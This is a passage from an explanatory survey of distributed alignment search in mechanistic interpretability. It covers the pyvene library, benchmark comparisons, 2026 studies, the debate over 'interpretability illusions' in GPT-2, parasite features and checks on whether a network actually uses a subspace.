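The first four settings form the configuration, which researchers can save and share. Researchers supply the prompts and token positions when they run the model. The library then attaches small functions, called hooks, to the chosen component. One hook saves the component's activation on the source prompt, and another overwrites its activation on the base prompt. Researchers compare the resulting output with "Rome" and update the rotation, as in the DAS training loop.

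The library has three trainable rotations: the full matrix of the original DAS, a low-rank version that stores only the directions to be swapped, and the Boundless version with learned masks. To run an original DAS experiment, a researcher selects the full rotation and fixes the number of dimensions to swap. For an experiment like the one on Alpaca, the researcher selects the Boundless version instead and lowers the masks' temperature during training. The library also has interventions that replace activations with zeros, add noise to them or only collect them.

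Wu and colleagues used the last of these to compare DAS with a linear probe, a classifier trained to read a property from activations. The model, Pythia-6.9B, had to continue sentences such as "Sarah walked because" with the right pronoun. The probe read gender with 100% accuracy at almost every layer and token, while one-dimensional DAS succeeded at far fewer places. So many activations contained information about gender, but swapping that information would not have changed the pronoun.

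Pyvene's flexibility makes it slower, and the paper lists training across several processors and machines as future work. Maintenance appears to be slow but has not stopped. Version 0.1.6 is dated 6 November 2024 in RepositoryStats' *stanfordnlp / pyvene*. The package page, Stanford NLP's *A Library for Understanding and Improving PyTorch Models via Interventions*, listed 0.1.8 as the current version in November 2026 and still describes pyvene as under active development. A copy of the repository's records made by Ecosyste.ms on 1 September 2025 shows new code that day and 17 open issues.

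### DAS against other methods

The Alpaca study compared algorithms but used only one method to find their variables. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), compared several methods on the same models, tasks and variables. Besides DAS, it tested swapping the whole activation vector and learning a mask that selects which features to swap. These features could be individual neurons, principal components (the directions along which activations vary most) or the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses each activation vector using a few features from a very large set.

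One task is a multiple-choice question about the colour of an object. The high-level model first finds the position of the right answer and then looks up its letter. If the right answer is fourth in the source, swapping the position should make the model give the letter of the fourth choice in the base. Another task, from a dataset called RAVEL, asks for a city's country, continent or language, and a swap of one attribute must leave the others alone. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average IIA across layers was as follows, with the best layer in brackets:

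| Method | Position of the answer | Letter of the answer | Continent of a city |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 77 (91) | 94 (100) | 75 (83) |
| Mask over neurons | 66 (73) | 86 (100) | 68 (80) |
| Mask over principal components | 53 (74) | 65 (99) | 62 (74) |
| Mask over autoencoder features | 58 (65) | 80 (99) | 64 (72) |
| Whole vector | 46 (68) | 77 (100) | 53 (62) |

The letter of the answer is an easy variable at the best layer, where even swapping the whole vector works every time. DAS has a clearer advantage for the position, which a method must separate from the letter. But on the carry-one variable in addition, a mask over neurons scored slightly higher than DAS in Gemma-2. Mueller and colleagues do not find the overall result surprising, because only DAS builds its features using the high-level model's predictions, while the masks use those predictions only to choose among existing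 features. The poor performance of sparse autoencoders is more notable, since their features did no better than plain neurons.

Later entries raised some of these scores. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report that one team added non-linear functions to DAS during training. On the continent task, the average for Llama rose from 75 to 84 with the simpler version and to 83 with the more complex one. The organisers warn that such flexible methods may find variables absent from the model, the risk that Sutter and colleagues identified for non-linear alignment maps. The organisers ask for more controls before anyone treats the gain as a better account of the network.

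### Studies from 2026

Researchers still use Boundless DAS on larger models. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026) studied texts that introduce a technician as "they", mention a customer as "she", and then leave a blank where the technician's pronoun belongs. A model might retrieve the technician's pronoun, repeat the most recent pronoun, or choose "he" because of a stereotype about the job. The team trained Boundless DAS for each mechanism at every other layer of six models.

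In Gemma-2-9B, the best IIA for retrieving the technician's own pronoun was 1.00, but that test mixed prompts on which different mechanisms can predict the same pronoun. On a dataset designed to isolate retrieval, IIA was only 0.52. Trinley and colleagues also tested the rotations for retrieval and stereotype on each other's data and found that they scored alike, while the rotation for the latest pronoun behaved differently. The evidence for three separate subspaces is therefore weaker than the score of 1.00 suggests. Their main result, that the three mechanisms together account for 91–99.5% of model behaviour, comes from a separate model fitted to swaps of whole vectors and does not depend on the learned rotations.

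A low-rank rotation also reduces the computation needed to choose a size. In their study of months and other cycles, Feucht and colleagues trained only a matrix with one column per swapped direction. For eight directions in Llama's 4,096 dimensions, that is 32,768 numbers instead of the 16.8 million in a full rotation matrix. This let them try every size up to 8 for months and weekdays and up to 16 for hours and ordinary addition. The largest usually worked best. Weekdays and hours gave the same result as months just before the MLP in layer 18, with an IIA of over 95% for the inputs.

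*Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) deals with scores that are neither high nor near chance. Its method starts with a candidate alignment and inputs that the network gets right. It links two inputs if swaps in both directions give the predicted outputs, then looks for large groups in which at least 98% of the pairs are linked. Finally, it trains a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to.

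Li and colleagues tried this on a small GPT-2 trained to compute "(A and B) or C". DAS aligned one early position with the final answer, with an IIA of 0.78. The largest group consisted mainly of inputs where "A and B" was false, so the answer depended only on C. The position therefore seems to hold C rather than the final answer, and the 0.78 reflects how often the two match. They found the remaining variables by repeating the procedure on "A and B".

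A second case used RAVEL and a version of DAS trained to change a city's language without changing its other attributes. Overall IIA in Llama-3.1-8B was 14.3%, but about 98% when both cities were English-speaking or both were Spanish-speaking. A subspace with no effect on language would also score well on those same-language pairs, because swapping the language between two English-speaking cities should change nothing. Swaps between cities with different languages mostly failed.

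## When a subspace controls the output but the network may not use it

A high IIA shows that swapping a subspace changes the output as the algorithm predicts, but the network may not use that subspace when it runs normally. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explained how this can happen and found an example in a language model. They called it an interpretability illusion, a label that the developers of DAS reject.

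### How a swap can open an unused path

The *null space* of a weight matrix is the set of vectors that the matrix maps to zero, so adding one of them to an activation vector doesn't change the matrix's output. The *row space* is the set of vectors orthogonal to every vector in the null space. Any vector is the sum of a null-space part and a row-space part, and only the row-space part affects the output.

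Makelov and colleagues illustrate the problem with a network that copies its input $x$. Its three hidden neurons have the values $h = (x, 0, x)$, and its output is $2h_2 + h_3$. The output does not depend on $h_1$. The neuron $h_2$ is called a *dormant direction* because it is 0 on every input, but changing it would change the output. Only $h_3$ carries $x$ to the output.

Now swap along the direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$, halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$, with 5 as the source and 1 as the base. The difference between the two activation vectors is (4, 0, 4), and its part along this direction is (2, 2, 0). The result is

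$$h^* = (1,0,1) + (2,2,0) = (3,2,1), \qquad 2\cdot 2 + 1 = 5$$

Swapping $h_3$ would also give 5, and the two swaps give the same output for every pair of inputs. But the subspace swap leaves $h_3$ at its base value of 1. It takes the difference between the inputs from $h_1$, which has no effect on the output, and adds half of it to $h_2$, which is the same for every input.

### The test on GPT-2

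MLP layers have many such directions. In GPT-2 Small, each MLP layer expands its input to 3,072 numbers and projects them back to 768, so at least 2,304 independent directions in the expanded space have no effect on the rest of the model.

Makelov and colleagues used indirect object identification, the same task as in the Pythia experiments. In this task, a sentence introduces Mary and John and then starts to say that John gave something to someone, and the model should continue with "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues had already traced how GPT-2 does this. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write information about whether the repeated name came first or second into the residual stream. Heads in layers 9 to 11 read that signal and copy the other name. The layer-8 MLP sits between the two groups and contributes little.

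Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction for name order inside this MLP and another in the residual stream just after layer 8. They tested both on names, objects, places and a sentence template that they had not used in training. Replacing the activation's component along either direction with the one from a sentence with the names in the opposite order should make the model answer "John".

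Their main measure was the *logit difference*, which is the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one, using the scores before the model converts them to probabilities. A fall of 100% removes the preference for the right name, a larger fall reverses it, and a negative fall means the preference grew.

| What they swapped | Fall in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
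| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its row-space part only | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its row-space part only | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Removing the null-space part of the MLP direction eliminates most of the direction's effect, even though that part has no effect on its own. The residual-stream direction keeps most of its effect when its null-space part is removed. Every direction in the residual stream can be read by some later component, so for this test Makelov and colleagues treated everything outside the 192 dimensions read by three of the name-copying heads as the null space.

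A larger subspace did not solve the problem. Swapping a 100-dimensional subspace in the MLP reduced the logit difference by 62%. Splitting each of the 100 directions into its null-space and row-space parts, then swapping all 200 parts, reduced it by only 17%. The subspace spanned by the 200 parts contained the original one but no longer tied the null-space parts to the row-space parts.

They also trained DAS on an MLP with random weights, adding to the real layer's output only the change that each swap caused. The direction they found reduced the logit difference even more than the original one, so the effect seems to depend on the MLP's position between the two groups of heads and not on anything it learned.

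Another possible explanation is that the MLP contains two subspaces that both carry name order and normally cancel out, so that swapping only one of them stops the cancellation. Makelov and colleagues cannot rule this out, but they consider it unlikely, partly because of the random-weight result. They also expect similar directions in every MLP between two components that communicate through the residual stream, and it would be surprising if all those MLPs took part in the task.

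They advise running DAS in the residual stream, which every update to a token position must pass through, and checking what the subspace does inside the model. For their own residual-stream direction, they found that the only heads whose output along it depended on name order were the ones Wang and colleagues had identified as the source of the signal.

### Objections from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, agree that such directions are common, but see them as facts about the geometry of networks. (Geiger was on both sides of this exchange, as a co-author of the version of the original paper published in 2024.)

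Their main objection concerns the null-space test. A faithful direction need not avoid the null space, because nothing forces a network to keep its activations out of it. In the toy network, the direction of $h_3$ splits into

$$(0,0,1) = (0,-0.4,0.8) + (0,0.4,0.2)$$

with the null-space part first. Wu and colleagues swap along the row-space part alone, again from 5 into 1, and get 1.8 instead of 5. The test would therefore reject the direction that Makelov and colleagues regard as the right one. A footnote adds that scaling the part to unit length, as the original code did, would make the loss even larger.

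A recalculation that appears in neither paper contradicts the footnote. At unit length the row-space part is $(0,2,1)/\sqrt{5}$, and the swap gives

$$h^* = (1,0,1) + (0,1.6,0.8) = (1,1.6,1.8), \qquad 2\cdot 1.6 + 1.8 = 5$$

So $h_3$ passes the test in the form that Makelov and colleagues used, but so does the supposedly illusory direction. The row space of this network is a single line that contains the row-space parts of both directions, so the rescaled swap is the same for both. Without rescaling, the illusory direction gives 2.6, which is closer to 5 than the 1.8 for $h_3$. Either way, the test cannot separate the two directions in the toy network. In GPT-2 the row space has 768 dimensions, so the test can give different results for different directions.

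Wu and colleagues are still right that a large null-space part does not prove that a direction is spurious. They also argue that the toy network has more than one correct description, and Makelov and colleagues accept that its labels are artificial. If we rotate the hidden layer so that $(1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$ becomes an axis, that axis carries $x$ to the output. A similar change of coordinates in GPT-2 would have to mix the MLP's activations with the residual stream. So whether the MLP direction is illusory depends partly on whether we treat the model's components as meaningful units. Makelov and colleagues do, because attention heads and MLPs tend to do different kinds of work.

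Another objection is that a direction that flips 4.2% of answers is a failed alignment. GPT-2 solves about 91% of these sentences, and anyone who judged DAS by IIA would reject such a direction. In their rerun, Wu and colleagues obtained an IIA of 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP, so choosing the location with the higher IIA would have given the right one.

Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They pointed out that several heads share the name-order signal, so a single component may matter without being able to flip the answer. The rerun supports this point, since each layer-8 attention head had an IIA of about 0% by itself but the attention layer's combined output reached 48%. An IIA near zero is a good reason to reject an alignment, but it doesn't show that the component has no role.

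Wu and colleagues also warn that the logit measure can mislead. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves but the answer stays the same. The warning is fair, but GPT-2 started with a much stronger preference for the right name. Its average logit difference was about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1. Reducing that difference by 46.7% leaves odds of about 6 to 1.

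Wu and colleagues' last objection is to a separate experiment on facts. Makelov and colleagues took pairs of prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", and trained a direction in an MLP of GPT-2 XL to make the model answer "Rome" for the Eiffel Tower. The effect vanished without the direction's null-space part. They suggest this explains why editing one MLP's weights can change a fact that the layer does not seem to store. Wu and colleagues reply that the experiment trained and tested each direction on one pair of facts, so the direction matches only the trivial algorithm "return the source's answer". That is a serious flaw in the facts experiment, but it does not affect the name-order test, which used new names and a new template.

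### Parasite features

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues accept that using the null space is not a fault in itself, but they object to combining two directions that are unrelated in the network's computation, one that separates inputs by some property and one that steers the output. The combination is a *parasite feature*, which behaves like a variable under swaps although the network never computes it.

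Their example is a made-up rule that masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. Under this rule, the model should continue "The man next to the counter" with "is" and "The woman next to the counter" with "are". No competent model does this, but a model that handles English well has a direction that separates men from women, which it needs for "he" and "she", and another that controls whether the verb is singular or plural. An alignment map can connect these two directions.

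Sutter and colleagues prove that an invertible linear map can make this connection if the two directions exist and the inputs are well enough separated. Let $d$ and $s$ be unit vectors for gender and verb number, at right angles to each other. A general linear map can measure along one direction and push along another, so it can carry out the swap

$$h^* = h_b + (d + \lambda s)\,\big(d\cdot(h_s - h_b)\big)$$

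where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the push. Suppose the gender coordinate is within 0.05 of −1 for men and of +1 for women. Suppose also that the verb coordinate is −2 for all these sentences, with singular verbs below −1 and plural verbs above 1. With $\lambda = 2$, swapping from a woman into a man moves the verb coordinate by about 4, from −2 to 2, and the verb becomes plural. A swap between two men moves it by at most 0.2, so the verb stays singular. Any $\lambda$ between about 1.6 and 10 would work.

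A rotation cannot amplify the push in this way. If it combines the two directions equally, it moves the verb coordinate by half the difference in gender, here from −2 to about −1, which is not enough to make the verb plural. The theorem for rotations therefore needs stricter conditions. In this example, the gender coordinates would have to lie below −3 or above +3, and inputs of the same gender could vary only by a limited amount. Parasite features are therefore harder to build with rotations, but still possible.

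### The experiments behind the theorem

The experiments used a map slightly more flexible than a rotation. It rotates the whole activation vector and then applies an invertible linear map to two of the new coordinates, one of which is swapped. In Pythia-1B, this map made the subject's gender control the verb. In Llama-3.1-8B, it aligned the carry-one variable of two-digit addition. For example, 27 + 64 involves a carry and 18 + 11 does not, so replacing the first sum's carry variable with the second's should change the first answer from 91 to 81.

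Plain rotations aligned both variables poorly, so these results do not show that ordinary DAS would have reported either one. The gender task in GPT-2 Medium may be an exception. A rotation did about as well there as the more flexible map and raised the relative odds of the intended verb form about twelvefold. Sutter and colleagues leave open whether the rotation had found a parasite feature, but it probably had, since the task's rule does not exist in English.

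Carry-one is the more worrying case, because a researcher might well expect a model to use it. To test whether Llama does, Sutter and colleagues removed the two-dimensional plane their map had found. Accuracy on addition was then 98.8%, compared with 99.1% for the intact model and an average of 99.12% after removing random planes. Nearly half of all pairs of final digits produce a carry, so removing the only record of it should have lowered accuracy far more. The same method could make the carry add or subtract any number from 1 to 9 with at least 96.6% accuracy, which no sensible algorithm for addition does.

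This is strong evidence that Llama does not depend on the plane, though other components may have made up for its loss. Llama may also represent the carry non-linearly somewhere else. Sutter and colleagues have no general definition of when two directions are unrelated. We can tell from English grammar that gender and verb number are unrelated. But a carry and the tens digit are related in any correct account of addition, so we need experiments on the model to decide whether their directions are unrelated.

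### Activations outside the normal range

Both kinds of false variable can involve activations that no input produces. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Satchel Grant and colleagues show that interventions often produce such activations. For example, if a network's normal activations fill a disc of radius 1, taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. Grant and colleagues also found that, in the Alpaca setting, activations after Boundless DAS swaps differed from natural ones by more than natural samples differed from each other.

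A swap can still give a valid result when it moves activations outside their normal range. In the toy network, even the uncontroversial swap of $h_3$ gives (1, 0, 5), which no input produces. This is harmless because only $h_1$, which the network ignores, has an unusual value. The other swap gives (3, 2, 1) and works by activating $h_2$, which is otherwise always inactive. Grant and colleagues call this a hidden pathway. They also construct a case in which a swap gives the expected answer in one context and a wrong one in another, so testing only the first context would not reveal the problem.

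Their partial remedy is an extra term in the DAS loss that pulls each swapped activation towards the average of natural activations with the intended variable values. On Alpaca, a small weight on this term reduced the divergence without lowering IIA. In small synthetic tasks, it also helped alignments carry over to new classes. They caution that a smaller divergence does not rule out hidden pathways. This approach probably misses parasite features, because they can push along a direction that the model normally uses, and the result may look like a normal activation.

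### Checking whether the network uses a subspace

Testing on held-out inputs is the minimum check. It could have exposed the directions trained on one pair of facts, and in the Alpaca study, testing on new price limits ruled out a subspace tied to one set of numbers. But a false connection can also hold consistently on new inputs. The MLP direction in GPT-2 kept its effect on new names, and the carry-one alignment worked on new sums.

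A second check, which needs no training, is to swap the whole component. If swapping one direction changes the output but swapping the whole component does not, as in GPT-2's MLP, the one-direction swap may have separated parts of the activation that normally change together. The comparison is less useful in the residual stream, where the whole vector carries every variable at that position.

Ablation, or removing the subspace, tests whether the model needs it. A small drop in accuracy is less informative than a large one, because backup components may have compensated for the loss. Ablation also requires a task the model can do, so Sutter and colleagues could not apply it to the imaginary rule about gender and verbs.

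For a two-dimensional alignment, plotting the whole intervention plane shows whether the direction that separates the inputs is also the direction that changes the output. Sutter and colleagues moved test prompts to points across the plane and recorded how the output changed. For both parasite features, the two groups of inputs were separated along one diagonal, while the output changed along the other. The original prompts all lay in a region where the output did not change. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, prompts with singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs.

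The scores from such checks also have sampling error. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) recommends stating which inputs and swaps a score covers and giving a confidence interval. With 1,000 test swaps, as in the carry-one experiment, the simplest 95% interval extends 4.3 percentage points on either side of the score. This interval is valid only if the researcher fixes the number of swaps in advance. The paper also provides wider intervals for researchers who look at the results as they come in.
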